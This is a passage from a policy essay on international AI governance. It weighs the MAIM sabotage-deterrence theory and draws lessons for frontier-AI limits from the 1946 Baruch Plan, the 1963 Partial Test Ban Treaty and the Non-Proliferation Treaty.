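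Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are more fragile than this. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best hardware for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but doing so would take time and money from its research.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed by a rival, so it might as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still steer a determined state towards safer research methods and raise its costs. They add that if the state ignored the threats, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

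A better reply is that a threat of sabotage much too weak to make a government stop alone might still persuade it to negotiate an agreement that stops both sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 20 to a state, continuing to race costs 1, and stopping alone or having its programme wrecked is worth nothing. The state will race rather than stop alone unless sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of success. If an agreement that stops both sides is worth 10, the state will prefer it to racing once that chance exceeds 45 per cent.

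The threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to accept a limit only if the sabotage would end once it accepted. If each side expected the other to keep interfering with its laboratories after an agreement, the threat would make both the agreement and racing less attractive.

### Retaliation, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Rehman and his co-authors also doubt that either country would carry out the threat. According to Mazarr, they believe neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to resist hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone and become dangerously unstable.

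Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do. They also say that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it. Secrecy would lower the risk of retaliation, but it would also make the sabotage a poor warning, because the target could not be sure which red line it had crossed, or whether a failed training run had been sabotaged at all.

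Critics often compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which works quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When the response comes | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What sets it off | A nuclear attack | A judgement about the rival's research |
| If a government waits | It can still retaliate | It may lose the chance to act |
| What keeps the balance | Each side's weapons can survive an attack | Each side's AI projects stay open to attack |

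A president with missile submarines at sea can wait for certainty before retaliating, because the submarines would survive an attack. Under MAIM, a government that waits that long may find that its rival has already won. Rehman and his co-authors fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia.

The last row of the table explains some of the odder advice in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper recommends that governments put data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival panics. It compares this restraint to the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. But the theory is meant for governments that have very little trust in their rivals, and a government would need considerable trust to leave its most valuable laboratories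 exposed.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics make too much of the nuclear comparison. They say their case rests on the particular features of AI, and that MAIM need only hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. This claim is more modest than the name suggests and easier to defend.

### Fear of a mistaken attack

A government could reject most of the theory and still want verified limits because it feared a pre-emptive strike. It might expect sabotage to fail and have no plans to attempt it, but still worry that a frightened rival would attack by mistake. Arnold describes how this fear could make an attack more likely, because each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence and so is tempted to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope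 of stopping the leader by other means.

Inspection helps here because it lets a state prove that it is not about to break out. In the earlier example, inspectors who cut the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 30 to about 80 per cent. The leader has the most to gain from inspection because its projects are the most likely targets of sabotage. This incentive therefore mainly affects the United States, whereas most of the others discussed so far give China or smaller states a reason to accept limits.

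However, governments could also reduce this fear without limiting AI. Mazarr suggests that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI and protect its infrastructure, including by hiding and dispersing some of it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI projects harder to disrupt. These measures would let American laboratories continue at full speed, so Washington would probably prefer them to a cap or a pause. But hidden data centres are harder to inspect, and a country that no longer feared attack would have less reason to accept a limit.

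MIRI also finds it circular to use threats to obtain inspections. A state is supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, but without inspectors it may not know when the threat applies. It could threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI projects, but that would be blackmail, which states tend to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and then move to inspections. That could work if spies can see enough to make the first threats believable, but Arnold's objection applies here too.

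### What would make the threat lead to an agreement

Both governments would have to believe that a rival with sole control of superintelligence would be intolerable, and that their own bid for it would probably fail. They would also need time. If automated research took a year to produce superintelligence, officials could protest, take small steps and negotiate, but if it took two weeks, they would be much more likely to attack. Even before any inspectors arrived, each side would need enough information to tell a breakout from ordinary commercial work. A working incident channel would help, because a government whose training run had failed could ask about it before retaliating.

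The two governments probably do not hold the necessary beliefs. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing sees the competition in these terms. American officials assume that they can stay ahead, and most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which the spread of useful AI matters as much as having the best model. Trump's belief that whoever wins the race wins everything also conflicts with the premise that nobody can win it.

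The CAIS Action Fund, the campaigning arm of Hendrycks's organisation, has urged American policymakers to implement the strategy, but neither government appears to have announced MAIM as its policy. Intelligence services may well have prepared ways to disrupt a rival's AI projects, since that is part of their job. But if they keep those plans secret, the other side has little reason to negotiate over them.

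## The atomic plan refused in 1946 and the test ban accepted in 1963

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American plan to put all dangerous atomic work under one international body. In 1963 the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. By then they had far more weapons and hardly trusted each other more than in 1946, so trust doesn't explain the different result.

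### The American plan and the Soviet answer

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. A group of American scientists and officials, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the first detailed plan for international control of atomic energy, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on bombs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons, and an inspector would have to work out which its owners intended. They therefore wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, so that any such plant outside its control would be an obvious violation. Rydell adds in *Going for Baruch* that they wanted the authority's plants spread among several countries, so that if one state seized the plants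 on its soil, others could quickly do the same.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and have the power to license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face immediate punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

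Baruch justified the rule on vetoes with an estimate of how quickly a country could break out. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the authority's plants might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He thought that left no time for a long debate over how to respond.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first and controls afterwards.

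| | American plan, 1946 | Soviet plan, 1946 | Test ban, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | All dangerous atomic activity | Making, keeping and using atomic weapons | Nuclear tests, except underground |
| When American bombs go | Last, once controls work | Within three months | Never |
| Who checks | An authority that owns plants and inspects others | A UN committee | Each state, with its own instruments |
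| Who punishes | The UN, without a veto | Each state's own courts | Nobody, but a party may leave at three months' notice |

Neither government changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history. *Time* reported in December that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility. On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report containing Baruch's main points, according to a newspaper article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union still had its veto in the Security Council, so the plan got no further.

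### Why a country close to its own bomb refused

Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949. When Baruch presented his plan, which set out stages but gave no dates for them, the Soviet Union was about three years away from ending the American monopoly on its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union needed three more years to build a bomb, that the plan's stages would have taken five years, and that Soviet work had to stop at the start. The Soviet Union would have faced an American monopoly for three years if it refused the plan, and for five if it accepted and everything went well. If the United States had walked out after four years, Soviet scientists would have resumed where they left off and had a bomb only after seven. The plan's benefit would have come in the later years, when neither country had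 bombs. But according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, so he had little reason to value those years.

The early stages would also have required the Soviet Union to give up information. They began with a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, while the United States revealed little of comparable value. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have stopped partway and lost little.

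Stalin's government was so secretive that inspection itself was unwelcome. According to the Department of Energy, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control.

American leaders had their own reasons not to offer more. Their armies were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and they saw the bomb as a substitute for those armies. Many also expected the monopoly to last, and a country that expects to stay far ahead has little reason to offer much for a rival's restraint. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was far too backward for that, and his view was common in Washington.

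### Whether any offer could have succeeded

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Dean Acheson, the official behind the original report, had succeeded in placing atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe are much more pessimistic, and think the plan faced so many obstacles that removing a few would not have saved it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a threat to the Soviet state. They can imagine the plan succeeding only in very different circumstances, such as if the two sides had been equal in military power, or if Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating.

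Stalin's files show that the Soviet position was not completely fixed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he kept building the bomb, and his delegates had good reason to appear cooperative at the UN. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

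The pessimists are probably right, though the United States never really tested the question. The Department of Energy says American officials did not consider concessions on the overall plan. They could at least have dropped the rule against vetoes, which would have shown whether the Soviet objection to it was serious or just convenient. Zaidi and Dafoe think the rule probably had no strategic value, because the only real punishment for a great power was war.

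### Fallout and a voluntary pause

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and they tested many of them in the open air. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, was far more powerful than its designers expected. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them later died. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to testing. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth, and parents in many countries joined the protests.

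The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a history by the American defence research organisation CNA, says that all three hurried through many more tests before the pause took hold seven months later. The pause lasted almost three years, while negotiators in Geneva tried to turn it into a treaty. The talks suffered badly when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began testing again, and the United States followed two weeks later. That October, Soviet scientists exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested.

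The pause was only a voluntary pledge, and Soviet scientists had evidently prepared a large series of tests while it was in force.

### The missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for about a week the two countries were close to nuclear war. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev then agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

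Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final answer read out on Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct emergency link. This "hotline" was a pair of teleprinters, because written messages are harder to misunderstand than interpreted phone calls. It was in service within ten weeks, whereas the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 still has no publicly known staff or procedures.

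The hotline was easy to accept because it limited no weapons and exposed no secrets. It may have made the leaders more comfortable dealing with each other, but it settled none of the disputes that had blocked a test ban.

### Three inspections or seven

The main dispute was about underground tests. An explosion in the air releases radioactive debris that winds carry across borders. In 1949, an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet test over the northern Pacific, without Soviet permission. But an underground explosion mostly produces a tremor, which could easily be mistaken for a small earthquake when measured from abroad. At Geneva in 1958, experts from both sides designed a monitoring system with more than 150 control posts on land and ten on ships. According to the encyclopedia article *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the experts thought that even with this system,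 inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

After the Cuban missile crisis, a test ban agreement seemed close. On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept inspections on Soviet soil. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that he would allow two or three a year. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. The United States lowered its demand to seven, and the talks stalled there.

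Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union had 100 unexplained tremors a year and that inspectors visited some of them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, inspectors would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 27 per cent with three visits and 53 per cent with seven. The four extra visits would have made a long secret programme much riskier, though inspectors would probably have missed a lone test either way.

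Each visit also put Khrushchev at a political and military disadvantage. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, says he often maintained that more than three a year would amount to spying. It adds that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many were necessary. Kennedy could not easily have accepted three, because many senators already thought seven too few.

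In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others also refrained. On 2 July, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, notes that Western governments had long favoured such a ban. Moscow had rejected their most recent offer of one in August 1962. This time the negotiators agreed on a text in only ten days, and ministers from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. The treaty needed no inspectors because each side could detect the forbidden tests from outside the other's territory, and satellites would soon watch for tests in space.

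### What each side kept, and who stayed out

The treaty did not require any country to give up warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union could continue to test underground, provided that no radioactive debris crossed their borders. The Soviet Union kept its territory closed to inspectors. The United States kept its larger arsenal and its greater experience of underground testing, but gave up the chance to match the enormous Soviet explosions of 1961.

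Kennedy needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The physicist Edward Teller testified that the ban would hamper work on missile defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, supported the treaty on four conditions: an active underground test programme, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the air at short notice, and better means of detecting Soviet tests. Kennedy accepted these conditions and confirmed his assurances in a letter to Senate leaders. By then, polls showed that a large majority of the public supported the treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

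The generals' conditions helped win those votes but also guaranteed that weapons development would continue. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and kept testing underground until the early 1990s.

France and China refused to sign. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 but did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, and China was a year away from its first test. Much like the Soviet Union in 1946, both would have had to stop or greatly complicate their work just as it was about to succeed, while the leading nuclear powers kept everything they had already built. President Charles de Gaulle objected that the treaty did nothing about those powers' arsenals, and China called it a fraud. Kennedy offered to discuss nuclear help for France if it signed, but de Gaulle wanted a force that did not depend on Washington. France continued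 testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The test ban survived without France and China because the United States and the Soviet Union were so far ahead that French and Chinese tests did not threaten either of them. The parties to an agreement on frontier AI could not ignore a determined follower only seven months behind.

### How much fear explains

Fear is clearly part of the explanation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation traces Kennedy and Khrushchev's private letters about a test ban to their experience in the missile crisis. But in the months after the crisis, when the memory was freshest, the two sides still failed to agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections. Fear led both leaders to return to the subject, but it didn't persuade either to accept the other's terms for inspection.

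Moving nuclear tests underground removed most of the fallout but did very little to prevent a nuclear war. Fallout harmed a country's own citizens, so a government gained something from stopping its own tests in the air even if its rival continued. That made the fallout problem much less like a prisoner's dilemma.

Cost is a weaker explanation. Khrushchev wanted more money for farming and housing, but the treaty allowed both countries to keep building and testing weapons, so it could not have saved him much.

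Alliance politics probably mattered more, especially to the timing. The Soviet Union and China were quarrelling openly by 1963, and talks between their ruling parties collapsed in Moscow that July, as the test-ban negotiators were meeting. Khrushchev no longer had much reason to avoid a treaty that China would hate, and this may help explain why he accepted in July 1963 what he had refused in August 1962. Kennedy worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. In a June speech quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he called it one of the greatest hazards of the time. Both governments also wanted West Germany to join, and it did.

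Better detection helped narrow the dispute over inspections. As American scientists learned to distinguish more earthquakes from explosions, Washington reduced its demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven. But detecting tests in the air had been possible since 1949, so progress in detecting them cannot explain why the treaty came in 1963.

Scientists from both sides had been discussing these problems at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name. Participants came as individuals, though some advised their governments. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested sealed, automatic earthquake recorders, later known as "black boxes", to reduce the need for inspectors. In his December letter, Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations. This is unusually clear evidence that an idea from such meetings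 reached a head of government. But the final treaty did not use the boxes, so Pugwash contributed more to the discussion than to the result.

Fear of nuclear war and the treaty's limited scope together best explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev accepted the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement, and the Soviet break with China made one easier for Khrushchev. They could then agree quickly because the treaty did not cover underground tests. Banning those would have required inspectors, and they were the tests both militaries most wanted to keep.

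### Objections to the comparison with AI

Many researchers distrust comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use them and collects the main complaints. Unlike a bomb, AI has uses throughout the economy, and software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies develop AI, governments do not agree on how dangerous it is, and it changes much faster than negotiators usually work. Zaidi and Dafoe make several of the same points about their own case, and add that the destruction of Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger before the talks of 1946 began. They also warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome of a single episode.

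Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even between very different technologies, because it can suggest ideas about rivalry, show what is likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will look equally unfair to its rivals. That conclusion depends on the positions of the leader and the follower, so it would apply to chips as well as uranium. The same is true of the problem with a plan that requires the follower to reveal its secrets before the leader gives up its advantage.

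This reply is partly right, but some differences between the technologies also change the bargaining. A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack gains little from building many more, so it can tolerate being somewhat behind. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. If there is no such point, a country that is behind would find its position harder to accept than the Soviet Union did in 1963, and the leading country would worry more about small violations. Companies also complicate any deal, because a government has to control its own developers before it can make promises about them to another government.

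The 1963 test ban, which still allowed underground tests, would be harder to copy for AI. Governments could limit the very large training runs that outsiders are most likely to notice and leave smaller experiments alone, and they could probably agree on that sooner than on a complete pause. But underground tests mostly improved weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union already had, whereas research outside an AI limit might produce the system that the limit was supposed to prevent.

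## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and what it gave states without the bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 1 July 1968, mostly restrained countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the test ban of 1963 had slightly restrained those that already had them. Five states could keep their weapons, and the others promised never to acquire any. About 190 states belong to the treaty today, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Membership is remarkably wide for such an unequal treaty, which makes it a relevant precedent for any plan under which a few countries keep frontier AI and the rest go without.

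### The bargain, article by article

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. A country that built its first bomb later can join only by giving it up, as South Africa did in 1991. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), treats nuclear-weapon states and other members differently in some articles and alike in others.

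| Article | States with the bomb | States without it |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | May not hand over weapons or help others make them | May not make, receive or seek help with weapons |
| III | No duty to accept inspection | Must accept inspection of all peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | Should share peaceful technology if they can | Keep the right to nuclear energy and may take part in exchanges |
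| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Same duty |
| X | May leave at three months' notice | Same right |

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with what they find. Between visits, they use seals and cameras to monitor the material. The agency cannot punish violations itself. Its board can only refer them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the same five states that the treaty allows to keep the bomb.

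Article III also forbids members to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without the bomb unless inspectors can track it. For years, suppliers applied this rule only to the goods they sold. A country outside the treaty could therefore buy an inspected reactor and also run a secret plant, while a member had to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. The main exporters did not close this gap until 1992, so for two decades a buyer lost little by staying out of the treaty.

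The disarmament article sets no deadline or numerical limits and provides for no inspections. A state that wants to leave the treaty must say which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but it alone judges whether they have. The treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, which gave members without the bomb some leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states. Those members gave up that leverage in May 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

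For many governments, the greatest benefit was probably having less to fear from neighbours who had also given up the bomb and had inspectors watching their reactors, though this benefit isn't explicit in any article of the treaty.

### Why Washington and Moscow cooperated

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty together, at the height of the Vietnam War. Each might have preferred a rule that let its own allies have the bomb. The political scientist Andrew Coe explains that neither could get such a rule because, if Washington let its allies acquire nuclear weapons, Moscow would do the same for its own (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*). President Kennedy worried, for instance, that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with a bomb.

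As a made-up illustration, an ally's bomb might be worth 1 to its patron and harm the rival by 3. Arming West Germany would then have benefited Washington if Moscow had done nothing. If Moscow had armed an ally in reply, each side would have gained 1 and lost 3. Each would also have lost influence over an ally that no longer needed its protection. The only rule both could support was one that applied to everyone.

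Miller gives more weight to China's first nuclear test, in October 1964. In 1963 American intelligence thought that India probably would not respond to a Chinese test with a weapons programme. After the test, it put the chances of an Indian programme at better than even. Washington began to fear that each new nuclear power would produce others. Coe objects that Kennedy had already begun discouraging allies from building bombs in 1961. The two accounts fit together quite well, since the fear of further proliferation explains why the Americans wanted a treaty and the Soviet role explains why it had to bind their allies as well.

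Soviet leaders cared most about West Germany, because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The treaty offered them a West German promise not to acquire the bomb and let them keep their own arsenal.

### How three allies came to accept it

West Germany had about the strongest protection any American ally has received. It had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons on its soil, some of which its own forces were trained to use. It still wanted a bomb. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes from its record between 1954 and 1969 that a guarantee may not be enough, and that the protector may also have to threaten to leave. Miller (2016), reviewing that work in *Article Review 50*, stresses that the threat had to come with an assurance that protection would continue if the ally complied.

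What counts as assurance is less clear. The United States had offered its allies a share in a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, the Multilateral Force. Moscow hated the idea, and when President Johnson dropped it, the West German government again showed interest in a bomb of its own. Miller finds no precise answer to how many troops, or what kind of consultation, would have reassured West Germany.

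West German industry feared that inspectors would carry off commercial secrets while competitors in Britain, France and the United States were not inspected. The final text allowed groups of states to make joint inspection agreements with the IAEA, so the European Community's own inspectors could keep much of the work. Johnson also offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to the agency. The offer did little for security, since everybody knew that the United States had bombs, but it made the arrangement less unfair. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975.

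South Korea began a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. It tried to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. Washington threatened to block loans for a power reactor and to reconsider its whole relationship with Seoul. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant the following year.

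The success did not last. Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 planning to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) describes a meeting that year at which a South Korean nuclear scientist asked for the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan, a promise to defend the country with nuclear weapons if necessary. The American ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had that promise and American nuclear weapons were stationed there. But the departure of the troops mattered more to the South Koreans than the promise. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but violations of the inspection rules continued into the early 1980s.

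Taiwan depended on the United States for arms, reactors and fuel. American officials made it dismantle its reprocessing work in the late 1970s, but some research resumed in secret. In January 1988 a senior nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, fled to the United States with evidence, and Washington had the reactor involved shut down. Taiwan's dependence on American arms and fuel is a better explanation for why it complied than a formal guarantee, because the United States had already ended their defence treaty.

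### Whether guarantees or sanctions did more

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines statistics for many countries with a study of South Korea and finds that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek the bomb. The political scientist Narang finds that a weapons programme is less likely where the alliance has precise terms and strong institutions.

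American security guarantees often failed to stop allies from wanting nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy counts 12 of 27 states under American protection that explored or pursued them during the Cold War. Lanoszka finds that five of 14 American allies in NATO had at least considered it by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. But the United States guaranteed countries that were in danger, which are the most likely to want a bomb, and these figures don't show how many more would have tried without a guarantee.

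The evidence on sanctions can mislead in a similar way. According to the reviewers of Miller's book, American sanctions stopped only three of 22 weapons programmes already under way. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that this record leaves out most of their effect. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made sanctions against a country seeking the bomb much more certain, which gave governments that relied on American trade and protection good reason not to start a weapons programme.

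In a hypothetical group of 20 governments that want a bomb, 15 depend heavily on the United States. If those 15 believe the threat of sanctions, they start no programme. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one. An observer would see sanctions fail four times out of five, though the threat had prevented 15 programmes.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He found that after the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States were less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme, and only isolated regimes still tried. He reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since.

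It is hard to credit sanctions alone because several possible causes changed within a few years. The treaty took effect in 1970, and the main exporters began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s. Miller's result holds when he accounts for which countries had ratified the treaty, but Matthew Fuhrmann, another of the reviewers, points out that the treaty's existence may have changed the behaviour of all countries, including those that had not ratified it. Lanoszka adds that Washington pressured South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other governments may not have learned much from it.

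Miller also thinks rewards worked less well than sanctions, but Coe disagrees. France and Pakistan expected American benefits whether or not they gave up their programmes, so the benefits gave them no reason to stop. The American chip controls do not depend on restraint either.

The evidence favours Miller on how to stop a dependent country from starting a weapons programme, and Lanoszka on how hard it is to stop one that has started. Guarantees and sanctions overlapped, because the United States could threaten to withdraw the troops a country relied on. Lanoszka warns that this threat can backfire, because fear of losing protection is what makes an ally want the bomb. He thinks economic and technological dependence provides better leverage.

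### The states that stayed out and the promises that lapsed

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had never joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it. But the test showed the weakness of Article IV, since the knowledge and equipment for a civilian programme can bring a country much closer to a bomb. A country with many reactors also needs foreign fuel, however, and has more to lose from sanctions. These pressures seem to have restrained South Korea and Taiwan, but they were too weak to stop India.

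The United States also applied its rules unevenly. It gave Pakistan military aid in the 1980s despite the country's nuclear weapons programme, because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It has long tolerated Israel's undeclared arsenal. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, exempted India from the rule that buyers must open their whole nuclear programme to inspection. India thus obtained much of what Article IV offers while keeping its bombs, which must have displeased the countries that gave theirs up.

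North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It could train its scientists while it was a member and leave when it was nearly ready.

Iran stayed in the treaty. After an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA found violations and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and wider inspections in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues note that it was still complying when the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Miller (2019) argues that sanctions remain useful only if relief is prompt and meaningful. The United States and Israel have since attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under inspection. Iran had broken its obligations earlier, but a government that compares Iran's fate with North Korea's could conclude that building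 a bomb is safer than accepting inspections.

The oldest complaint concerns Article VI. American and Russian stockpiles are far smaller than in the 1980s, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and China is building more. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed text for the third consecutive time. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over wording about Iran's programme. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for the lack of any new commitment on disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found strong verbal support for the treaty but weak action to back it.

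No state has left the treaty since North Korea, so most members evidently still think it serves them. American protection looks less certain, though. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes an active debate in Seoul and Tokyo about acquiring nuclear weapons, driven partly by doubts about the American nuclear umbrella.

### What leading AI states could offer the rest

Washington and Beijing might find it easier to agree on limits for others than for themselves, as Washington and Moscow did in 1968. Neither would gain if dozens of governments could each train a model able to break into well-defended networks. A treaty could let both keep their frontier programmes while requiring all other states to stay below a compute threshold. It would not reduce the risk of an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory, which many supporters of limits fear most.

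Such a treaty would need to offer the other states something. Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing safe applications of AI, as the IAEA supports nuclear energy and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry. Their cases show that agencies offer such help, but not that governments joined because of it. South Korea and Taiwan backed down when they stood to lose something they already relied on, which suggests that a continuing supply, which can be cut off, is more persuasive than a one-time gift.

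Influence over the agency is another possible reward. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, 13 go to states with advanced nuclear technology. An AI agency could reserve seats for countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies control parts of the chip supply. These seats would be easy to grant, but they would hardly persuade a government to give up an important industry.

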